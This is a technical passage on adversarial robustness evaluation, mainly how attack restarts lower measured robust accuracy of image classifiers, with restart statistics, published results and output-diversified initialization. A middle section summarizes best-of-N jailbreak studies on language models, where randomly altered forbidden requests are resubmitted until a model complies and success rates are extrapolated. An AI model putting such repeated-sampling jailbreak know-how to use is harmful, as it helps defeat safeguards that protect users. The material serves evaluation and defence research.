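If pᵢ is the value of p for image i, the expected robust accuracy on N images is the average chance of surviving all R runs:

expected robust accuracy after R restarts = (1/N) · Σ (1 − pᵢ)^R

An image contributes 0 if the model misclassifies it without any attack (p = 1), and 1 for any R if no run can find an adversarial example for it (p = 0).

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. In each run, the attack has no chance of breaking 550 of them, a 0.9 probability of breaking each of another 400, and a 0.02 probability of breaking each of the last 50.

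| Restarts | Survivors among the 400 easy images | Survivors among the 50 hard images | Expected robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 49 | 63.9% |
| 10 | 0 | 40.9 | 59.1% |
| 20 | 0 | 33.4 | 58.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 6.6 | 55.7% |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 55.0% |

Accuracy falls by almost 5 points between the first restart and the tenth, and by less than 1 point over the next ten. The true limit is more than 3 points lower still, because 33 breakable images still count towards accuracy after 20 restarts, though on a graph the search would seem to have converged at about 58%. The early drop came from easy images that were broken within a few restarts, so it can't be used to predict how many restarts the others need.

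The average p also doesn't predict how many images would survive ten restarts. It is 0.80 among the 450 breakable images, and 41 of them would survive, whereas practically none would if they all had that value.

A smaller test set can hide the decline. With 100 images in the same proportions, five are hard, and there is a 44% chance that restarts 11 to 20 break none of them. The evaluator would then report the same accuracy at 10 and 20 restarts.

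*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) took a flat stretch of this kind as reassuring. It reported that the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained with a penalty on large logits levels off at nine restarts. Nine restarts leave 83% of images with p = 0.02 unbroken, so a plateau there is weak evidence that they are robust. Mosbach and colleagues had already reduced other models trained with such a penalty to 5% accuracy or less, using larger steps, longer runs and up to 10,000 restarts.

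Some flattening of the graph is unavoidable. The chance that an image first breaks on restart R is p(1 − p)^(R−1), which is greatest when p = 1/R. For the twentieth restart the maximum is 1.9%, so that restart lowers accuracy by at most 1.9 points on average, whatever the test set. Adding one restart is therefore a weak check of whether more restarts would break more images. Doubling the number is a better check, because going from R to 2R can break up to 25% of the images at any R. In the example, doubling from 10 to 20 restarts breaks another 7.5 images on average, doubling from 20 to 40 breaks 11.1, and doubling from 40 to 80 breaks 12.4, so the losses per doubling are still growing where the ordinary graph looks flat.

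The table gives averages, and a real evaluation also involves luck. *Diversity can be Transferred* measured this by running an attack 3,000 times on MNIST and 100 times on CIFAR-10, then repeatedly drawing smaller sets of 1,000 and 20 runs. The accuracy figures varied less as the number of restarts grew. An evaluator who has recorded n runs on an image, of which c succeeded, can also skip the redrawing. The chance that R runs picked from those n all failed is:

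C(n − c, R) / C(n, R)

Here C(n, R) is the number of ways to choose R runs from n. If 2 of 100 runs broke an image, there is a 64% chance that 20 runs picked at random from the 100 would all fail to break it. Averaging this chance over the images gives the curve for up to n restarts, but not for more.

De Amorim's stopping rule for k-means++ uses the Good–Turing estimate, in which the number of results seen exactly once in r runs, divided by r, approximates the chance that the next run produces something new. An evaluator can apply the same idea to broken images. The number of images that exactly one of R runs broke, divided by R, estimates how many new images the next restart will break. After 20 restarts in the example, the estimate is about 13.6/20, or 0.68 images, and the true expected number is 0.67. Counting distinct PGD end points instead would be useless, because leftover starting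 noise can make nearly every one unique. The method requires the attack to keep working on an image after its first success.

### Why the last images take so long

Real test sets have many values of p, and a common way to describe their spread is the Beta distribution. Its density is proportional to:

p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1)

The number a controls how many images have p close to 0, and b controls how many have p close to 1. When a is below 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches 0, so very hard images are common.

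Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the share of items that survive R tries under this model:

surviving share = Γ(a + b) · Γ(b + R) / ( Γ(b) · Γ(a + b + R) ) ≈ constant · R^(−a)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. When a = b = 1, every p between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the surviving share is exactly 1/(R + 1). After R restarts, the attack has succeeded on almost all images with p well above 1/R and on very few with p well below it. The survivors are therefore roughly the images with p under 1/R, and under a Beta distribution their share shrinks as R^(−a), which explains the general formula.

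Each tenfold increase in restarts therefore multiplies the surviving share by 10^(−a), which is 0.32 when a = 0.5 and 0.63 when a = 0.2. Reducing the surviving share by 90% takes 100 times as many restarts when a = 0.5 and 100,000 times as many when a = 0.2.

A robust model has some images for which p, the chance that a restart succeeds, is exactly 0. A Beta distribution alone can't represent them, because it implies that enough restarts will break every image. Feng and colleagues include an extension with a separate group of unbreakable images, so the success rate levels off below 100%. Suppose 55% of images are unbreakable and p for the rest follows a Beta distribution with a = b = 0.5. Robust accuracy is then 62.9% after 10 restarts, 57.5% after 100 and 55.8% after 1,000.

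An evaluator who has only the first two figures can't tell that there is a floor at 55%. Both figures also fit a curve with no unbreakable images, which falls as R^(−0.039). That curve predicts 52.6% after 1,000 restarts and continues towards zero. Extrapolating a restart curve therefore requires an assumption about the images that have never broken, about which the evaluator has the least information.

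### Fits to attack data

The best recent tests of these models use language models. Researchers send many randomly altered versions of a forbidden request and count the request as broken if the language model complies even once. The arithmetic is the same as for restarts, although a language model usually also samples its words at random, so the same input can fail once and succeed the next time.

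On any single item, the failure rate should fall exponentially with the number of tries, but earlier work had found that the average over items falls as a much slower power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found both patterns in data from 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent a when the density of p, the chance that a single try succeeds on an item, behaves like p^(a−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, only such densities, which include the Beta distribution, produce a power law. Llama 3 8B did not follow one, because every harmful request succeeded within the allowed number of tries and so none had the very small p that slows the average decline.

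Feng and colleagues fitted the Beta model directly. They combined three attacks, two language models from 2024 and 2025, and two automatic judges of success, and ran 10,000 tries per request to establish the true rates. They then predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries from only 100. The obvious method estimates each request's p as its share of successes and puts that into 1 − (1 − p)^R. It was wrong by 12.04 percentage points on average, largely because a request with no successes in 100 tries gets p = 0 and can never break. Their preferred method estimates a from all requests together and extends the surviving share from its measured value:

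surviving share after R tries = surviving share after n tries · (n/R)^a

Its average error was 1.66 points. For example, if 10% of requests survive 100 tries and a is 0.5, the formula predicts that 3.2% survive 1,000.

The Beta model passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations, with *a* between 0.15 and 1.44. In the other three, an unusually large share of requests broke either almost always or almost never. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which some requests broke on nearly every try and many others rarely did, much like the two breakable groups among the 1,000 images. A single Beta distribution did not fit. Because many requests had survived all 100 tries, the researchers added a group with *p* = 0, but the mixture still did not fit.

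Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself, finding that the exponent drifts upward as tries accumulate. He also suggests that the late exponential fall seen in some data comes from the limited size of the test set. The 1,000-image example illustrates this second point. No breakable image has a p below 0.02, so once the easy ones are gone, the number of breakable survivors halves about every 34 restarts. Every finite test set has a smallest nonzero p, so its number of breakable survivors must also eventually fall exponentially.

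None of these studies tested PGD on images, so their values of a should not be applied to image classifiers. They do support the general explanation that a few very hard items can keep the average falling slowly for a long time. They also show that a fit can predict the results of ten times as many tries quite well, even when its assumptions are only roughly right.

### What a series of failures proves

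An image that survives R restarts still yields information about p. If p were large, R failures in a row would be unlikely. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a series satisfies (1 − p)^R = 0.05, which gives an upper 95% confidence bound:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/R) ≈ 3/R

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations, and said the approximation holds above 30 cases. For 20 restarts, the exact bound is 13.9%, while the rule gives 15%. The exact bound is 2.95% for 100 restarts and 0.3% for 1,000.

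The bound applies to one image chosen in advance. For it to hold for all 557 survivors of 100 restarts at once, the limit must rise from about 3% to about 9%. Neither limit shows how many survivors are breakable. In the example, an average of 6.6 survivors are breakable, all with p = 0.02, which is below both limits.

p depends on the attack and on how its starting points are drawn. Changing the step size, the loss or the starting distribution changes p, and failures under the old settings put no limit on the new value. An image can have an adversarial example even if p = 0. If gradient masking keeps runs from moving at all, p is just the chance that random noise fools the model.

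In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) devised a way to catch attacks that fail for such reasons. They keep all but the classifier's last layer and draw random points both well inside the perturbation ball and on its boundary. They then train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart, and use it only if it separates them perfectly. The boundary points are then adversarial examples, because the modified classifier puts them in a different class from the original image. An evaluator runs the original attack on this classifier and compares it with random sampling that uses about as many queries, to check that the task isn't trivial.

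If an attack can't find an adversarial example that is known to exist, its failures on the original model are poor evidence of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 evaluations failed. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and the team showed that the other two could also be broken.

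## How measured robust accuracy falls as restarts increase

The per-restart success probability is unknown for most images, so the effect of restarts has to be measured experimentally. A clean experiment changes only the number of restarts and keeps the model, images, ε, step size and steps per run the same. Many published comparisons change several of these at once, because an evaluator who has the compute for more runs usually makes them longer too. Researchers have measured falls in robust accuracy from 0 to 34 percentage points, and most of that variation comes from how the model was trained.

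### Large falls on bumpy loss surfaces

Mosbach and colleagues attacked each of their models in three stages, using 1,000 random test images per dataset. They first made one run with settings common in 2018. They then searched over step sizes and step counts and made one run with better settings. Finally, they kept those settings and added restarts, so the difference between the last two stages is due to restarts alone.

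On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the basic attack took 40 steps of 0.01. The stronger attack took 200 steps of about 0.2, and the last stage repeated it from 10,000 starting points. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ε was 16/255, twice the common limit. The basic attack on these datasets took 10 steps of 2/255, the stronger one took 400 steps of 4/255, and the last stage used 100 restarts.

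Some of the models were trained with clean logit pairing, the training method behind the loss histograms described earlier, and some with logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalizes differences between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version.

| Dataset and training method | Basic steps, one run | Better steps, one run | Better steps, many restarts | Fall from restarts alone (points) |
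|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 25.0 |
| MNIST: logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 34.0 |
| MNIST: adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 4.7 |
| MNIST: adversarial training with ALP | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10: clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10: logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10: adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 0.9 |
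| Tiny ImageNet: logit squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet: released ALP model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% | 6.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet: adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% | 3.2 |

The effect is largest for logit squeezing on MNIST, where better step settings lowered measured robust accuracy by 31.6 points and restarts lowered it by another 34.0. The step settings probably matter so much because they limit how far a run can travel. A black pixel can only get brighter, by at most 0.3, and 40 steps of 0.01 cross that range once with ten steps left over. A run that starts in a poor direction therefore has few steps in which to turn back, whereas a step of 0.2 can jump over a small peak. The split between the two causes also depends on the order in which they were added. If the team had first given the basic attack 10,000 restarts, the drop attributed to restarts might have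 been larger or smaller.

The paper reports robust accuracy at only two points, 39.0% after one run and 5.0% after 10,000. If every tenfold increase in restarts cut accuracy by the same proportion, as in the power law described earlier, accuracy would have been about 23% after 10 restarts, 14% after 100 and 8% after 1,000. The real curve may have had another shape, but if it followed this one, an evaluator who stopped at 100 restarts would have reported a robust accuracy about 9 points higher than the 10,000-run result.

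A different attack, SPSA, did not expose the problem as fully. SPSA estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at nearby points instead of computing it. In the one run by Mosbach and colleagues, it reduced the logit-squeezing model's accuracy to 54.1%, below the basic PGD attack's result but far above 5.0%.

Drops in percentage points are hard to compare when few images survive the first run. On CIFAR-10, restarts lowered the logit-squeezing model's robust accuracy by only 5.3 points, but only 70 of 1,000 images had survived a single run, and restarts broke 53 of them. For the adversarially trained model, restarts broke 9 of 76 survivors. Similarly, on MNIST, restarts broke 87% of the images that had survived one good run against logit squeezing, and 5% of the equivalent images for adversarial training.

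Restarts can also change which of two models looks better. On MNIST, adding ALP to adversarial training seemed to raise robust accuracy by 1.4 points under the basic attack and by 1.1 points under the better one. After 10,000 restarts, the model with ALP was 2.3 points worse. This difference of 23 images in 1,000 is only weak evidence that ALP does harm, but the apparent benefit had disappeared. Comparing two defences with one run each assumes that restarts would lower the accuracy of both by about the same amount, but here they lowered it nearly twice as much for the model with ALP.

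The attacks on Tiny ImageNet were targeted: each run tried to make the model predict one chosen wrong class. When the target was chosen at random, a restart could change the target class as well as the starting point. Mosbach and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with the target fixed as the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability, which is a cleaner test of the starting point. The adversarially trained model's accuracy was 28.9% under the basic attack, 27.8% with better steps and 21.8% with 100 restarts. Someone who had only lengthened the runs would have seen accuracy fall by 1.1 points and might have concluded that the attack had converged, although restarts lowered accuracy by another 6 points.

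### Smaller falls after adversarial training

The most heavily attacked models in this literature are the adversarially trained networks that Mądry and colleagues released with public leaderboards. Several groups have reported results for the MNIST network at ε = 0.3, and these can be ordered by how much effort went into the attack.

| Steps × restarts | Accuracy of the MNIST network | Reported by |
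|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 92.52% | Chiang and colleagues |
| 500 × 1 | 91.91% | Chiang and colleagues |
| 100 × 50 | 89.62% | public leaderboard |
| 100 × 50, tuned | 89.03% | Gowal and colleagues |
| 1000 × 180 | 88.49% | Gowal and colleagues |
| 1000 × 1800 | 88.21% | Gowal and colleagues |

The single-run figures come from *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019), which used them as a baseline for an attack with random step sizes. Making the run five times longer lowered accuracy by 0.61 points, while increasing the number of 100-step runs from one to fifty lowered it by 2.90. Gowal and colleagues then lowered accuracy by another 0.59 points by tuning the attack without changing the number of steps or restarts. These comparisons combine results from different research groups, which may not have tested the same copy of the network, since Mądry's laboratory released more than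 one.

The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the number of restarts. Going from 180 to 1,800 restarts broke 28 more images in a test set of 10,000 and raised the number of gradient evaluations for each surviving image from 180,000 to 1.8 million. When Gowal and colleagues pooled the successes of all their attacks on the network, including those that used other losses, they found only three more broken images, which lowered accuracy to 88.18%.

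On the CIFAR-10 network, at an ε of about 8/255, Chiang and colleagues list robust accuracy of 47.04% for one run of 20 steps, 45.29% for one run of 100 steps, and 45.21% for ten runs of 20 steps. Extra steps and extra restarts lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount, 1.75 and 1.83 points. Together, those reductions would bring accuracy to 43.46%, but Gowal and colleagues reached only 44.51% with 180 runs of 1000 steps, so longer runs and repeated runs must have broken many of the same images. The drop from 45.21% to 44.51% can't be credited to steps or restarts alone, because steps per run increased fiftyfold and restarts eighteenfold.

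A proper curve for CIFAR-10 comes from Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They added 500,000 unlabelled images to the training set and used an existing classifier to label them. They then trained a robust network on the enlarged set. With ε = 8/255, 40 steps and a step size of 0.01, its accuracy was:

| Restarts | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 to 20 |
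|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.7% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.4% | 62.4% | 62.4% | 62.3% |

The decline is only slightly larger than the noise, since repeating the same attack changed the result by about 0.05 points. Doubling the restarts from 2 to 4 lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and the next two doublings lowered it by 0.1 each. The step size mattered more. With five restarts of 40 steps, accuracy was 62.8% at a step size of 0.005, 62.5% at 0.01 and 63.0% at 0.02. A poor step size could therefore make the attack miss more vulnerable images than fifteen extra restarts would find.

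Carmon and colleagues stopped at 20 restarts to follow common practice, and they warned that far more might lower accuracy further. They had in mind a result in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019). Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially trained a network on small versions of ImageNet photographs, and then briefly on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 57.4% against a 20-step attack and 57.2% against a 100-step attack. Marius Mosbach, an outside tester, then ran the 100-step attack from 1,000 random starts and measured 52.9%.

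The measured fall was 4.3 points, but the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points, because Mosbach used 1,000 of the 10,000 test images and a random sample of that size can easily be 3 points too high or too low. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't give Mosbach's step size, and a better one would have lowered accuracy even without restarts. If accuracy on Carmon and colleagues' curve kept falling by 0.1 points per doubling of restarts, their network would lose only about 0.6 more points between 20 and 1,000 restarts. Either one network has considerably more hard images than the other, or something besides restarts contributed to Mosbach's figure.

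Carmon and colleagues also attacked the pre-trained network. Their five runs of 40 steps left its accuracy at 57.7%, so the attack was slightly weaker than a single run of 20 steps at a smaller step size, which left it at 57.4%. They had tuned their attack on their own model, and the settings evidently did not carry over. The five-restart result gave no sign that accuracy could be near 53%.

In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) varied steps and restarts separately on ImageNet. They tested three adversarially trained models at ε = 16/255: a standard ResNet-152, a version with extra layers that remove noise from its internal features (DENOISE), and their own model, S3TA, which processes parts of the image in sequence. The attack targeted a random class and used a fixed step size of 1/255.

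| Steps × restarts | ResNet-152 | DENOISE | S3TA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 39.77% | 46.16% | 47.76% |
| 100 × 10 | 39.37% | 44.68% | 47.27% |
| 100 × 100 | 39.15% | 44.68% | 47.09% |
| 1000 × 1 | 37.41% | 43.57% | 46.74% |
| 1000 × 10 | 36.51% | 41.91% | 46.09% |
| 1000 × 100 | 35.75% | 41.37% | 45.78% |

Restarts lowered accuracy more when the runs were longer. A hundred restarts lowered the accuracy of ResNet-152 by 0.62 points at 100 steps and by 1.66 points at 1,000 steps, and the other two models show the same pattern. This is probably because many 100-step runs stop before they reach a peak. Restarting such a run gives another unfinished climb, while a longer run reaches the top of whichever peak it is on, so the differences between peaks affect the result. For all three models, one run of 1,000 steps also lowered accuracy more than 100 runs of 100 steps, with a tenth of the computation.

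Dividing each fall in robust accuracy by the number of tenfold increases in restarts puts the experiments on one scale. All rows except the first are for adversarially trained models.

| Model | ε | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy | Fall per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing (Mosbach and colleagues) | 0.3 | 200 | 1 to 10,000 | 39.0% to 5.0% | 8.5 |
| MNIST (Mosbach and colleagues) | 0.3 | 200 | 1 to 10,000 | 92.7% to 88.0% | 1.2 |
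| MNIST, public network (Gowal and colleagues) | 0.3 | 1,000 | 180 to 1,800 | 88.49% to 88.21% | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, public network (Chiang and colleagues) | about 8/255 | 20 | 1 to 10 | 47.04% to 45.21% | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, extra unlabelled data (Carmon and colleagues) | 8/255 | 40 | 2 to 20 | 62.7% to 62.3% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 8/255 | 100 | 1 to 1,000 | 57.2% to 52.9%, on different samples | 1.4 |
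| ImageNet, ResNet-152, targeted (Zoran and colleagues) | 16/255 | 1,000 | 1 to 100 | 37.41% to 35.75% | 0.8 |

For adversarially trained models, a tenfold increase in restarts has typically lowered measured robust accuracy by 0.3 to 2 percentage points. The larger drops mostly come from experiments that begin with a single run, because the first few restarts find adversarial examples for images that any one run has a fair chance of missing. The smaller drops come from experiments that begin with more restarts. These models date from 2017 to 2019, so the range is not a forecast for a stronger model trained today.

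### Why a flat curve may reflect the attack

Gowal and colleagues tested when restarts stop helping. They attacked four robust CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 with 200-step runs, raising the number of restarts in stages from 20 to 180. Regular PGD's performance stagnated on all four, and they describe adding restarts as ineffective. One natural conclusion is that PGD had found an adversarial example for every image that had one.

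That conclusion was wrong. With the same number of gradient evaluations, an attack that targeted each wrong class in turn lowered measured robust accuracy from 44.51% to 44.05% on the public CIFAR-10 network and from 53.70% to 53.07% on a network trained with TRADES. In a test set of 10,000, those differences correspond to 46 and 63 images that had adversarial examples within the allowed distance, which 180 runs of 1,000 steps each had failed to find.

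Gowal and colleagues attribute the plateau to images on which very few starting points lead to an error, as in the harder version of their one-dimensional example. To support this, they measured how much the gradient changes inside the ball around each of ten test images. They picked 100 random points in each ball, computed the gradient of every logit at each point, and checked how many independent directions the gradients covered. For the CIFAR-10 networks, a few directions accounted for most of the variation, so the models were close to linear near those images. Mądry's MNIST network was much less linear.

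This difference fits the results on the two datasets. On a nearly linear model, most random starts lead to the same corner of the ball, so p is close to 0 or 1 for each image. The first run breaks the images with p near 1, and further runs mostly repeat it, so the curve flattens within a few restarts. On the MNIST network, the gradient changes direction inside the ball, so different starts reach different peaks, and the curve was still falling after 180 restarts. Gowal and colleagues concluded that the number of restarts mattered much more than the choice of loss on this network.

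A plateau can also come from runs that are too short. In the results of Zoran and colleagues, DENOISE had a robust accuracy of 44.68% with 10 restarts of 100 steps, and the same with 100 restarts. A single run of 1,000 steps lowered it to 43.57%, and restarts at that length lowered it further, to 41.37%.

Robust accuracy could still fall well below 41.37%. Zoran and colleagues tried one run of 250 steps with Adam, an optimization method that adjusts the size of each pixel's step using earlier gradients. It reduced robust accuracy to 32.99% for DENOISE and 26.38% for ResNet-152, about 9 points below the best results from 100 restarts of 1,000 steps. The Adam run used 250 gradient evaluations per image, compared with 100,000 for the restarts.

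Few of the additional errors were predictions of the target class. Adam made DENOISE predict that class on 35.04% of images, compared with 32.54% for a single 1,000-step PGD run, so most of the lost accuracy must have come from images misclassified as other classes, which robust accuracy also counts as errors. When the team dropped the target and pushed the model away from the true class, 200 steps reduced DENOISE's robust accuracy to 7.5%. They had preferred random targets because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed by confusing two similar breeds of dog. That is a reasonable choice for comparing models, but a restart curve from a targeted attack levels off at the limit of that attack, which here was more than 30 points above the model's accuracy under an untargeted attack.

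A later check on CIFAR-10 shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, tested a network trained with adversarial weight perturbation, a method that disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 53.92% against a 100-step attack, whether run once or ten times, and 53.87% against a single run of 1,000 steps. A combination of six 100-step attacks with different losses and update rules reduced it to 49.80%, so about 4 images in every 100 had an adversarial example that neither more restarts nor more steps had found.

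Addepalli and colleagues took their model's stability under restarts as a sign that it did not mask its gradients, and they supported this with other tests, including an attack that uses no gradients. Restarts alone would be a poor test of masking. They expose masking caused by the bumpy loss surface that Mosbach and colleagues found, because some starts get past the bumps. But when the gradient is rounded to zero, no run can move, and the curve stays flat at a high accuracy. A steep restart curve is good evidence that single runs were unreliable, but a flat one can result from a robust model, a nearly linear model, an attack with the wrong loss, or a gradient of zero. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs a different attack or a test like the one Zimmermann and colleagues devised, which uses images with known adversarial examples.

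### Classifiers that use random noise

Some defences add random noise each time they classify an image, so the same input can get different answers. Restarts need more care with these defences because the usual rule counts an image as broken after a single error, which may be due to chance.

Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time on an image, whatever change an attacker makes within the ball. A 20-step attack checks the prediction 20 times, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. With ten restarts there are 200 checks, and the chance rises to 87%. On a test set of such images, measured accuracy would fall from 82% with one run to 13% with ten. The curve would look like the one for logit squeezing, even though submitting the unchanged image 200 times would lower measured accuracy just as much.

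Whether such errors matter depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A 1% error rate is a weakness if a real attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until the system makes a mistake, but it isn't evidence that a particular change to the image fools the model.

Addepalli and colleagues found this problem in their own defence. Their classifier adds Gaussian noise to an internal layer, repeats this 100 times, and predicts the class that gets the most votes. It can also reject an image if the votes are too divided. Voting makes chance errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them. They estimate that an image they count as correctly classified still has a 0.45% chance of a wrong prediction each time it is classified. An attack that checked such an image 100 times with fresh noise would have about a 36% chance of getting at least one error. They point out that even an unchanged image will probably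 be rejected if it is classified often enough.

To fix this, they draw one set of noise vectors and use it for the whole series of attacks on an image. The same input then always produces the same output, so an error can only come from a change in the input. With the noise fixed, ten restarts of 100 steps lowered accuracy from 54.61% to 54.57%. Among the images the classifier accepted, accuracy fell from 67.89% to 67.72%. Both changes are small, so the starting point had little effect on how often this attack succeeded.

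Fixing the noise solves the counting problem, but the attack may then find a change that works only with the chosen noise vectors, and the deployed classifier will draw new ones. A careful evaluator would therefore classify each adversarial example many times with fresh noise, and do the same with the original image to measure how often it is misclassified by chance. If the original is wrong on 1% of draws and the changed image on 60%, the attack has found a real weakness in the classifier. If the rates are 1% and 2%, it has mostly found a weakness specific to the fixed noise.

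Another common approach averages the gradient over many noise draws at every step, so that no single draw determines the attack's direction. Addepalli and colleagues tried averages of 10, 50 and 100 draws. Accuracy without rejection was 54.4% to 54.6%, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary attack, so averaging did not help against this defence. It also requires a separate gradient computation for each draw at every step, which leaves less computation for restarts.

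### Restart counts in recent papers

The experiments with hundreds or thousands of restarts are mostly from 2018 and 2019. Recent papers that use restarts as a routine check tend to use far fewer. Among the 2025 and 2026 papers described earlier, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* and the study of differential attention use three random starts. The work on multi-agent path finding uses five, and *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* uses five at each step size. Four papers are too few to describe the whole field, but all four use far fewer restarts than the counts at which measured robust accuracy was still falling in the older experiments.

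Small restart counts like these can expose an obviously unstable attack, but they reveal little about a single image. If an image survives three independent runs, the attack's success probability per restart could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. After five runs, it could be as high as 45%. The error is smaller when averaged over a test set, because most images are either easy or very hard to break. On the network of Carmon and colleagues, stopping at four restarts instead of twenty would have raised the reported accuracy by 0.2 points. On the pre-trained network of Hendrycks and colleagues, measured accuracy was 4.8 points higher with five restarts than with a thousand, though part of that gap may come from the smaller sample and different attack settings.

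A few restarts are also more likely to be enough for comparing models than for measuring the robust accuracy of one. The comparison in the study of differential attention held up under three starts, though so few starts offer only limited reassurance. The two adversarially trained MNIST models of Mosbach and colleagues kept their order when the step settings improved, and switched order only at some point between the first restart and the 10,000th.

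## Output-diversified initialization

Uniform random starts barely change a classifier's logits, so on a nearly linear model most restarts repeat the same gradient ascent. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, proposed choosing starting points by their effect on the logits. Before each run, their method (ODI) picks a random direction in logit space and takes two gradient steps that move the image's logits in that direction. The attack, usually PGD, starts where those steps end. The expanded final version of the paper, *Diversity can be Transferred*, repeats the main experiments with slightly different step counts and also applies the idea to black-box attacks.

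### How ODI picks a starting point

Let f(x) be the list of C logits that the classifier returns for an image x. For each restart, ODI draws a list w of C weights, one per class, each uniform between −1 and 1. It then moves to a point in the ball where the weighted sum of the logits, w · f, is high:

```
for each restart:
    x' = uniform random point in the ball around x
    w  = one random number between -1 and 1 for each class
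    repeat 2 times:
        x' = project(x' + ε · sign(gradient of w · f at x'))
    run PGD, or another attack, from x'
```

An ODI step is a PGD step that replaces the loss with w · f and uses ε as the step size, so it requires one gradient evaluation. In an ℓ2 ball, the step uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's sign.

ODI gives the true class a random weight, like any other class. About half the time that weight is positive, which tends to raise the true-class logit and move the starting point further from misclassification. The PGD run then has to undo that change. ODI allows these bad starts in exchange for variety, since the next restart draws a new w.

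### A two-pixel example

Take a linear classifier with two pixels and three classes, and let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to the pixels. Apart from constants, the logits are:

f₀ = 2d₁ + d₂

f₁ = −d₁ + 3d₂

f₂ = −2d₂

Suppose the first restart draws w = (0.5, −0.8, 0.2). The gradient of w · f is the same weighted sum of the three logits' gradients:

0.5 · (2, 1) − 0.8 · (−1, 3) + 0.2 · (0, −2) = (1.8, −2.3)

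Its signs are (+1, −1), so ODI moves toward the corner (+ε, −ε). A second restart with w = (−0.6, 0.9, −0.1) moves toward the opposite corner, (−ε, +ε).

| | First restart | Second restart |
|---|---|---|
| w | (0.5, −0.8, 0.2) | (−0.6, 0.9, −0.1) |
| Gradient of w · f | (1.8, −2.3) | (−2.1, 2.3) |
| Starting point for PGD | (+ε, −ε) | (−ε, +ε) |
| Change in the three logits | (+ε, −4ε, +2ε) | (−ε, +4ε, −2ε) |

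In both cases, each logit rises if its weight is positive and falls if its weight is negative. If class 0 is the true class, the first start favours class 2 and the second favours class 1, so the two PGD runs can begin by moving toward different wrong classes.

Two steps of ε are enough to reach the corner from anywhere in the box, because no pixel starts more than 2ε from its value at the corner, and the projection removes any overshoot. With ε = 0.10, for example, a first restart that begins at (−0.04, 0.07) moves to (0.06, −0.03) and then to (0.16, −0.13), which the projection clips to (0.10, −0.10). In a linear model, the initial random point therefore has no effect on where PGD starts, which varies only with w.

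### How far the logits move

In two dimensions uniform noise already spreads the starts well. ODI has much more to offer on images with many pixel values, where noise mostly cancels out. The earlier rough calculation for a linear model, with Gaussian-like gradients, extends to ODI if the gradients of different logits are also independent and of similar size. The shift in the logit of class i, as a share of the largest shift that any allowed change could produce, is then about:

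wᵢ / ‖w‖₂

This is typically 1/√C, or about 32% with ten classes. Uniform noise on a CIFAR-10 image manages about 1.3%.

That difference affects how often a start avoids a misleading rival class. In the earlier example with 3,072 pixel values, uniform noise would have put the right rival ahead about once in 300,000 starts, while an ODI start with three classes and the same assumptions does so nearly half the time.

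Tashiro and colleagues measured the spread on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255. They drew ten starts for each of 100 test images and averaged the pairwise distances between the starts, then between the points that 20-step PGD reached from them. They also compared the directions of the loss gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

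| | Uniform starts | ODI starts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between starts, in pixels | 1.42 | 2.18 |
| Distance between starts, in logits | 0.38 | 6.41 |
| Similarity of gradients at the starts | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Distance between end points, in pixels | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| Distance between end points, in logits | 0.57 | 1.09 |
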